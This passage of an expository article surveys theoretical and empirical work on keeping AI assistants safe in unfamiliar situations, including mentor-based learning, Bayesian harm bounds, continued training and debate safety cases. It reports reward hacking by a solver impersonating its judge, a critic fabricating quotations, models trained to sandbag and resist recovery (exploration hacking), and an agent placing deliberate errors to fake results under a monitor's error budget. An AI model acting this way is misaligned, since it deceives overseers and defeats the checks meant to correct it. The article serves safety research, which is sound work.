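The theorem assumes that the correct rule is in the class and that the class isn't too flexible. With a million examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 1% for $d = 100$ but exceeds 1 for $d$ above a million, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ measures the flexibility of the class. For almost any new input, a large network can represent a rule that fits the training examples but gives a different answer, so a learner that refused whenever such rules disagreed would refuse nearly everything unfamiliar. The theorem doesn't limit refusals in the new job, and no theorem could,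 since the training examples might leave the answer to every input there open.

The search in step 2 can also be very slow. Since 2023, Adam Klivans and colleagues have studied an alternative called testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner runs a test on unlabelled data from the new job and either accepts or rejects the whole job. If it accepts, its error there is low with high probability. It must also accept, with high probability, when nothing has changed. For example, suppose the correct rule divides the plane along a line through the origin, and the training data have narrowed the line's direction to a range of 3.6 degrees. If the training inputs have a symmetrical Gaussian distribution, about 2% of them fall where the correct label is still uncertain. The learner measures the share of new inputs that fall there, and rejects the job if it is 40%. Klivans and colleagues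 have fast algorithms for such dividing lines in many dimensions and for some other simple classes, mostly with Gaussian or uniform training inputs, but nobody has one for a transformer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about the model. Suppose a judge model splits probability between "allowed" and "forbidden" for each requested deletion. The company collects 999 past requests that it didn't use in training and whose correct answers it knows. It is willing to miss the correct answer 5% of the time.

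1. Score each past request by 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the judge was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest, because $0.95 \times (999 + 1) = 950$. Say it is 0.70.
3. For a new request, keep every answer whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.
4. If one answer is left, act on it. If both are left, ask a person.

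The assistant acts if the judge's confidence is 90%, and asks if it is 60%. The answers the assistant keeps include the correct one with probability at least 95%. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 999 old requests and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new request's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (leaving ties aside), so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest.

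This works even if the judge's probabilities are inaccurate, as those of language models often are. Plaut reports a study of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often that answer was correct. It still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, especially in more capable models, and conformal prediction can use that difference.

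The 95% is an average over all requests, including those on which the assistant asks. If the assistant keeps both answers for 90% of requests, it can't miss the correct one there. It could then be wrong on half of the other 10%, where it acts, and the average would still be 95%. A company that wants to know the error rate when the assistant acts has to estimate it separately.

Exchangeability fails as soon as the job changes, and then the 95% guarantees nothing. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021. Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate that the company wants, $\alpha_t$ the rate used for request $t$, and $m_t$ equal to 1 if the method missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. After each request,

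$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the method keep more answers next time. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method keeps every answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the method keeps none and is certain to miss. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ requests gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1|}{\gamma T}.$$

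With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 5\%$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 10,000 requests, the right-hand side is at most $0.96/100$, or about 1 percentage point. The long-run miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be between about 4% and 6% for any sequence of requests.

The theorem is impressive for something so simple, but it guarantees little about any particular case. It allows up to about 600 misses in 10,000 requests, and all of them could be deletions of somebody's only copy. The method also becomes more cautious only after detecting a miss.

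### Why irreversible mistakes defeat ordinary regret bounds

Learning theory has the same weakness when applied to actions instead of predictions. Most algorithms with regret bounds try every kind of behaviour and gradually favour what works. Their total regret over $T$ steps typically grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps that is about 1,000, or 0.001 per step on average. This is excellent if a unit of regret is a wasted minute, but if it is a wiped database, the bound allows the learner to wipe about a thousand databases.

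Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to 0 forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. No learner can guarantee a good result, because it can find out only by taking an action it can't undo. Some theorems avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, or that someone periodically resets the system. Others compare the learner with the best that anyone could do from the state it has reached, so a learner already in Hell counts as performing perfectly.

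### Asking a mentor

A learner that can ask for help doesn't have to try the dangerous action. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the learner sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. Two quantities should tend to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. One is the fraction of steps on which the learner asks. The other is the learner's total chance of catastrophe, minus the mentor's. (For a total to tend to zero, the learner has to be more careful at every step when it expects a longer run.)

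The learner needs a way to apply the mentor's advice in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation: in situation $s$, taking the action the mentor would take in $s'$, instead of the one the mentor would take in $s$, lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. With $L = 0.5$ and a distance of 0.02, using the advice for $s'$ in $s$ adds at most 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

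This isn't enough on its own. They prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one section teaches the learner nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong there about half the time. Each wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or roughly 1 in 80,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

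The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This means either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that aren't too concentrated in unlikely places. The method in the 2025 paper goes as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The learner looks through its stored examples for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that action.
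3. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, it asks, copies the mentor, and stores the example.
4. Otherwise it acts on the prediction. It also asks on a small random fraction of these steps, so that the predictions keep improving.

The prediction algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one is, because the learner only takes actions that were right in a nearby situation. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times $L\varepsilon$. Suppose one number describes each situation, $L$ is 1 and $T$ is 100 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The learner then asks for help on about 1% of steps and makes about 100 mistakes, which add about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

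Plaut and colleagues then prove that the same method earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. The learner can lose at most all its remaining reward from one bad action, so if the total risk of such an action is about 1%, it loses about 1% of the possible reward. They believe this is the first proof that a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment.

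Unlike the verification methods, the guarantee also holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. This is because the learner never observes the risks, so it behaves the same way whichever definition is used. The company would therefore need a mentor who avoids harm instead of a written specification of harm, and the mentor is probably easier to find.

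The guarantee takes a very large number of steps to become useful. When $n$ numbers describe a situation, the added risk and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks a question both shrink roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Getting both down to 1% takes about $10^8$ steps for $n = 1$, $10^{44}$ for $n = 10$ and $10^{404}$ for $n = 100$. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers. The learner starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, so existing data might help a great deal, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, but the theorem doesn't yet include any. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

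Local generalisation is also hard to check. The learner doesn't need to know $L$ or how to represent situations, as long as it can compute the exact distance to the nearest stored example. But "delete the staging database" and "delete the production database" differ by one word, and a distance that treats them as close would make $L$ enormous. A good distance would have to reflect the consequences of an action, and being able to compute such a distance amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

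If no mentor is available, a learner may still have a safe fallback. Plaut describes a 2026 theorem by Liaw and Plaut in which the learner either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns 0. The policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from them. If the reward is 1 in a familiar situation and $L$ is 2, then at a distance of 0.6 it is at least −0.2, so trying the policy there loses at most 0.2. The learner explores outward from the familiar region and abstains further out. Its average regret tends to zero if the situations are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails in most long tasks, because each action changes the next situation. Abstaining is also safe only if stopping is safe, which it may not be in the middle of a database migration.

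### Considering every plausible theory of the world

Older work uses Bayesian inference instead of distances. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and a weight for each. It then raises the weights of the models that predict its observations well.

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defined a pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor. The agent takes its most probable models of the world, in order, until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The first predicts that a plan is worth 10, and the second that it is worth −100. With the level at 85%, the agent considers only the first model and goes ahead. With the level at 95%, it considers the first two and defers to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic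 agent probably never causes an unprecedented kind of event. They also proved that, in the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that the performance result compares the agent and mentor from situations the agent has already reached, so it wouldn't count the harm of having entered a bad state that the agent can't escape.

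Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) does take that into account, and its learner can even outperform the mentor. The method assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and takes the best action with some positive probability. The learner can then treat any action it sees the mentor take as safe, and choose the best of those actions. If the mentor takes the best action 1% of the time, the learner needs about 300 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But as Plaut and colleagues explain, the method also assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of situations. The bound is therefore of little use for an assistant that reads emails, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice.

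Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use Bayesian inference as a guardrail around another system. Before each action, the guardrail computes an upper limit on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the limit is too high. In the version for data that aren't independent, the argument starts from the weight $w_t$ of the true theory. If that theory is on the list, $1/w_t$ is a supermartingale, so on average it doesn't grow. As with the certificates for learned controllers, this limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

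$$P(\text{at some time, } w_t \le \delta w_0) \le \delta.$$

If the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, then with 95% confidence its weight always stays above 0.05%. So the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory with a weight above 0.05%. With 95% confidence, the true probability of harm is no higher than that.

The limit can be very cautious. Suppose a theory with a weight of 99% gives an email a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and a theory with a weight of 0.2% gives it a 40% chance. The limit is then at least 40%, so the guardrail blocks the email. If the second theory is right, the company wants the email blocked. But if the list of theories is long enough, some surviving theory will predict a high chance of serious harm from almost any action.

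This guardrail is part of what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations with theories and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. The proposal is attractive because such a system could check an assistant that nobody understands. But the theorem assumes exact Bayesian weights, and any real Scientist AI would have to approximate them with a trained network, which could itself make errors on unfamiliar inputs.

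| Method | What must include the truth | Main practical obstacle | What it needs from a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A learnable class of policies, which must include the mentor's | Exact distances between situations; very many steps | Safe advice at any time |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The list of world models | Bayesian weights and worst-case planning | A mentor worth matching |
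| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | A finite list of hypotheses | Bayesian weights; finitely many situations | Only safe actions, and sometimes the best one |
| Harm bound (Bengio and colleagues) | The list of theories | Bayesian weights and a search for the most alarming theory | No mentor, but a safe alternative to a blocked action |

All four methods rely on realisability. The assumption seems most plausible for the first, because a class that includes one supervisor's decisions can be much smaller than a list that includes a correct theory of the world. However, the mentor in the theorem follows a fixed rule, but real supervisors get tired, disagree with one another and change their minds. They may also lack context. A supervisor who is asked a question at step 23 of a 40-step migration has to understand the first 22 steps to give a useful answer.

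### Can a system tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

Every method that asks for help or abstains needs a signal that the situation is new. CoinRun is a good test because a person can easily see that the coin has moved, but a policy trained with the coin in one place handles the change badly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one policy with the coin always at the far right and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first policy on 1,000 levels with the coin moved and let it request its next action from the mentor.

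They tried several signals for deciding when to ask. Five used the policy's own uncertainty, for example by asking when the probability of its most likely action was lower than in 80% of training steps. Two more used Deep-SVDD, an established anomaly-detection method, on either the screen image or the policy's internal representation of it. All of them did better than never asking, but asking equally often at random moments clearly beat the five uncertainty signals and did about as well as Deep-SVDD.

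Trinh and colleagues watched the runs and found that the policies using the uncertainty signals mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when they passed the coin. To find out why, they trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to ask. The network that received the screen as input asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the policy's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The policy had never needed the coin to earn reward, so its internal state apparently didn't represent the coin at all, and a detector that reads only that state can't detect that the coin has moved.

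Plaut reports a larger follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the policy asks for help. The baseline gives the mentor a random selection of levels from the start. The elaborate detectors, Deep-SVDD and an ensemble, didn't beat it. The two best methods were simple ones that asked for help either when the policy's highest action probability was low or with a fixed probability at every step. Average returns across all methods ranged from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, and even the best two were only moderately successful.

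Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works because the policy becomes more likely to ask the longer a level takes. At 1% per step, a policy that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking, while one that wanders for 500 steps has a 99% chance. Plaut notes that this succeeds only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the request would come too late. The company's assistant might likewise delete a database before it asks.

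These policies are small and were trained from scratch on a single task in one game. A language model is trained on text about nearly everything, so it probably does represent whatever corresponds to the coin, but it may not act on that representation.

### Telling language-model agents to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tried a very simple method on language models, telling them that they could stop. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important information. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it isn't clear which person is meant. Another language model simulated the tools, with the aim of making each situation as hazardous as possible, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, graded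 safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

One added instruction said only that the agent could quit whenever it wanted. Average safety rose by 0.17. A more specific instruction said that the agent must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. That raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages conceal large differences between models:

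| Model | Safety without the option | Safety with the specific instruction | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

So a model can often recognise a risky request and carry it out anyway unless someone tells it to stop. That instruction is easy to add. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and was hardly less helpful, which looks almost too good. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed, which is plausible given their initial average helpfulness of about 1 out of 3. But the benchmark contains only hazardous tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon safe ones. Plaut adds that the experiment used a single benchmark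 and can't separate the effect of the option to quit from that of the general reminder to be careful. A score of 2.2 out of 3 is also far from a guarantee.

An obvious objection is that a misaligned system wouldn't ask. Plaut agrees that such a system would probably misreport its uncertainty, but intends the proposal for the training process, where a system that is uncertain about its own objective has a reason to ask because the answer helps it pursue that objective. This reply works for the algorithms in the theorems because training can't alter their rule for asking, which is a fixed comparison between a distance and a threshold. In a language model, however, asking is a learned behaviour and can fail in new situations like any other.

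The company can take part of the decision away from the model. A program like the one that blocks forbidden writes can require a person's approval for every deletion, payment or outgoing email, however confident the assistant is. This guarantees that the assistant asks before any action on the list, but someone has to think of each action beforehand, and a person who approves two hundred emails a day will soon stop reading them.

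## Can continued training replace a guarantee about new situations?

The company can also keep training the assistant after release. For example, raters could judge the assistant's work in its new job every week, and the company could retrain it on their judgements. The assistant may handle the first few unfamiliar requests badly, but those requests then become part of its training data. The company would then need a theorem that bounds the total damage the assistant does while it learns, rather than one about situations it has never seen.

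### A bound on the total loss

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) made this argument for what he calls a low-stakes setting, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. He first splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. Suppose that at some point an aligned system, one that does what its developers want, permanently replaces the assistant. The company can expect a total value of 100 if that happens before the first decision, 99 if it happens after the first or second, and 96 if it happens after the third. The losses from the three decisions are then 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the total loss of 4. Each loss includes the decision's later consequences.

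The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

$$O\big(\rho\,k\sqrt{T}\big).$$

- $T$ is the number of decisions.
- $\rho$ is the largest difference in value that any single decision can make.
- $k$ is the latency, the number of decisions before training catches up. The system that makes decision $t+k$ has learned from everything up to decision $t$.
- The $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

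The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from the theory of online learning, and the proof for $k=1$ is short. Let $w_t$ be the model's weights at step $t$, $w^*$ the weights of the model we want to match, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss at $w_t$. Training moves the weights by $-\eta g_t$, so

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the model's loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most $g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$. When the equations for all $T$ steps are added, every distance except the first and last cancels. If the first distance is $D$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, the total excess loss is at most $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2T/2$, which equals $DG\sqrt{T}$ for $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$.

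The proof doesn't assume that the inputs come from any particular distribution, so it holds even if the distribution shifts or an adversary picks the inputs.

Christiano concedes that he can't prove such a bound for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but he expects something similar to hold. If training can't find the best possible model, that limits the aligned system as well, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument is plausible but heuristic.

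Even where the bound holds, it takes a long time to become useful. Ignoring the constant, it is vacuous until $T$ exceeds $k^2$. With $k = 100$, the bound after 10,000 decisions is $10{,}000\rho$, which is the loss if every decision is as bad as possible. After 100 million decisions it is $1{,}000{,}000\rho$, or an average of $0.01\rho$ per decision. The bound also limits only the total loss, so if the system's loss so far is $1{,}000\rho$ below the bound, its next 1,000 decisions could all be as bad as possible.

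### When one decision can do all the damage

Like other regret bounds, this one doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. Over 100 million decisions, it allows an average loss of a penny per decision if the worst decision wastes £1 of somebody's time, but £100,000 if the worst decision wipes a customer database worth £10 million. That guarantee is no use to a company that one wiped database would ruin, and retraining afterwards would only reduce the chance of a second.

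At least the formula makes this visible, because $\rho$ includes the lasting cost of a bad decision.

The company can lower $\rho$ with backups, spending limits and required approval for deletions. It must also prevent the assistant from interfering with its own retraining, because the argument fails if a few decisions can stop the corrections.

Low stakes don't make a system safe, either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the steps. Retraining corrects only what the raters recognise as bad, and his argument assumes a perfect training objective. He chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding such an objective. So a safety claim that relies on continued training has to show that judgements about the policy's behaviour are accurate,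 rather than that the policy will behave well in new situations.

### A safety case built on debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to win debates, to get accurate judgements on work that people can't check alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program, which one system writes and another reviews. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a single call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version, so the judge only has to look up which version is installed.

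The safety case by Buhl and colleagues combines debate with the low-stakes argument. Their research agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, which replaces one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. They have to defend four claims:

1. **Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.** Neither debater could do much better with any other policy. The support would be a proof that efficient debaters at such an equilibrium exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that it levelled off in the right place.
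2. **At any such equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.** This needs a theorem about the game and evidence about the human judges.
3. **The error rate stays below some slightly higher $\varepsilon$ during use.** The developers subject every answer and action to debate and retrain the system every $k$ steps, so it remains under the same pressure as in training.
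4. **An error rate of $\varepsilon$ can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.** This rests on the design of the datacentre and an analysis of what sabotage would require.

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee. It shows that if training converges to its best possible result, the system has the desired property. The argument is appealing because nobody has to inspect the model's goals or foresee the situations it will meet. However, real training stops after a finite time and may not have reached the result the theorem assumes.

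The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can check the system's answers against the truth on questions that people can't answer. Buhl and colleagues compare the answers with those of an imaginary computation that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge evaluating each branch. With ten possible replies at each of ten turns, there are 10 billion branches, and a debate follows just one. The developers have to show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as the full computation, and that those answers are true. Training should average out judges' random mistakes, but not the biases they share. A debater could also change a word's meaning between branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice.

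### Obfuscated arguments

The first theorem about debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters face the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater gives an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test (Miller–Rabin) that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But to find it they would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater has to guess, and after three rounds of splitting has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked the false claim every time. Barnes reported this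 problem in experiments with human debaters too.

Prover-estimator debate lets the honest side express uncertainty instead of guessing:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low. If the subclaim probabilities imply 0.8 and the earlier figure was 0.3, a prover who said "too low" earns 0.5 times the weight of that round.
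4. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the example, the estimator can treat each range as equally likely to be the only one that contains a factor, which is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimator's probability for it is probably off by only 0.1, and in the next round by only 0.01, so the prover gets almost no reward.

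### What the theorem proves

An honest prover also has to be able to win, which requires an assumption called stability. An argument is stable with constant $c$ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $cs$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $s$, no matter how the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. If a random 50 of those 200 turn out to be flawed, each of the 200 has a 25% chance of being flawed, but the majority is certain to disappear, so $c$ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has $c = 1{,}000$, because an error in one random step is enough to break it.

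A debate with one level of subclaims shows how stability protects the honest prover. Let the estimator's first probability be off by $e$, and its probabilities for the subclaims by at most $s$. By stability, the subclaims imply an answer within $cs$ of the truth, so the prover earns at least $e - cs$ in the consistency check, which has weight $1/c$. It then picks the subclaim with the largest error and earns $s$ in the final check, which has weight 1. The total is at least

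$$\frac{e-cs}{c} + s = \frac{e}{c},$$

whatever the estimator chooses for $s$. Lying about the main question saves the estimator at most $e/c^2$ in the opening round, so with $c$ above 1 it loses more than it gains.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover whose arguments are stable earns a reward of at least $1/c^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. They also prove that for every prover strategy, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about $1/c^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. With $c = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest prover earns at least 0.0039, while one that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.0023. Developers could therefore tell from the reward whether training had worked.

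This doesn't require a dishonest prover's arguments to be stable. If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe.

Under the resulting guarantee, the prover is right on more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions at any approximate equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a policy and the estimator responds to it. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is more than 95%. But with the same $c$ and $d$, at most 1 question in 25,600 may lack a stable argument, and at most the same share may have subclaims that the prover can't answer. Training must also come within 0.00004 of equilibrium, on a scale where a single payoff in the last round can be as large as 1.

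The estimator's task is also demanding. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, the theorem's upper limit on its computation is about $6 \times 10^{19}$ steps per bit of the question, ignoring constants. The full argument has only 1,000 branches, so checking all of them would take far less computation. A trained network may need much less than the limit, but the proof doesn't show that it does. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, so it establishes that a good estimator exists without giving developers a way to find one.

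The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, and it treats human judgement in the last round as the truth. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, and the July 2026 version corrects this. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case with this protocol in mind before either version was public.

### Do debate and its judges work in practice?

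The best evidence so far that debate training helps is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in the ordinary method, but in debate the same model also wrote a critique, and the critic earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver didn't get.

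Under the ordinary method, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Under debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under the ordinary method, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point difference in the peaks, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

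The debaters were not honest at the end, though. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but it learned during training to attack them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training.

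They also tested solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other and found that neither improved much after about 40% of training. This supports the part of the first claim about training levelling off, but it can't show that no better strategy exists.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts but did not train anything on them. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one system defends its answer and nobody replies. On programming and logic problems, debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It had no measurable effect in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones,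 and the judges tended to summarise a critic's objections without checking them. With only five pairings, their explanation for the difference is still a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues describe the study as a test of one narrow prerequisite of the debate safety case.

The theorem ultimately relies on human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

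That is real progress from a low start, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The figure may understate what people can do, because these judges had to decide the whole question after three short turns per side. Recursive debate would leave them a much smaller question. The results for AI judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

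The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results for AI judges. Debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, and language models playing the part of those people were correct 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Whether a developer can replace human judges with simulated ones, as the safety case assumes, probably depends on the model and the questions.

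### Why converged training may not be an equilibrium

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a strategy would earn twice the usual reward, but the model uses it only once in a billion attempts. In a million attempts, there is a 0.1% chance that the model tries it at least once. The reward curve goes flat and training appears to have converged, although a much better policy exists.

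The model may avoid a strategy simply because it never found it. It may also limit its exploration deliberately, which is a form of exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. In a debate, a critic might know an argument that would expose the other side and never use it, so that training never rewards such arguments. The two debaters could then settle into a stable pattern in which both are dishonest. The theorem doesn't apply to this pattern, which isn't an equilibrium because one of the debaters could do better by changing strategy.

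Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing large rewards. They say that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones, and call this a major gap. They have several ideas:

- A second model could learn to predict how much further exploration would pay.
- Developers could sample many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and check that the trained model does at least as well.
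- They could keep training one debater while holding the other fixed. If the fixed one's reward hardly falls, it probably has no hidden weakness. This test fails if the debater still in training is holding back too, which is a concern when both come from the same model.

Training can also get stuck by accident. Buhl and colleagues believe that exploration hacking is the main way for training to miss the equilibrium, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

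Jang and colleagues showed that the behaviour is possible. They fine-tuned reasoning models to underperform deliberately on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to recover the lost ability with reinforcement learning. Some models resisted this while doing as well as before on other tasks. When current frontier models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings than when it was in their instructions. They mainly lacked the tendency to act on such reasoning.

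The countermeasures worked fairly well. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could detect the resistance, as could adding noise to their weights. Fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly restored the hidden abilities, but developers won't have such examples for work beyond human ability. Researchers had also built the resistance into these models, and a model that developed it unaided might hide it better. The study covers attempts to bring out a model's abilities, not the alignment training that matters for the debate safety case.

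### Errors that a model can place

Suppose everything works and the agent's error rate is at most 0.1%, which allows about ten errors in a run of 10,000 actions. Suppose also that faking a research result takes eight particular wrong actions. If errors occur independently at random, the chance of getting all eight wrong is at most $0.001^8$, or 1 in $10^{24}$. But if the agent chooses where to err, it can take all eight wrong actions and still stay within the 0.1% limit.

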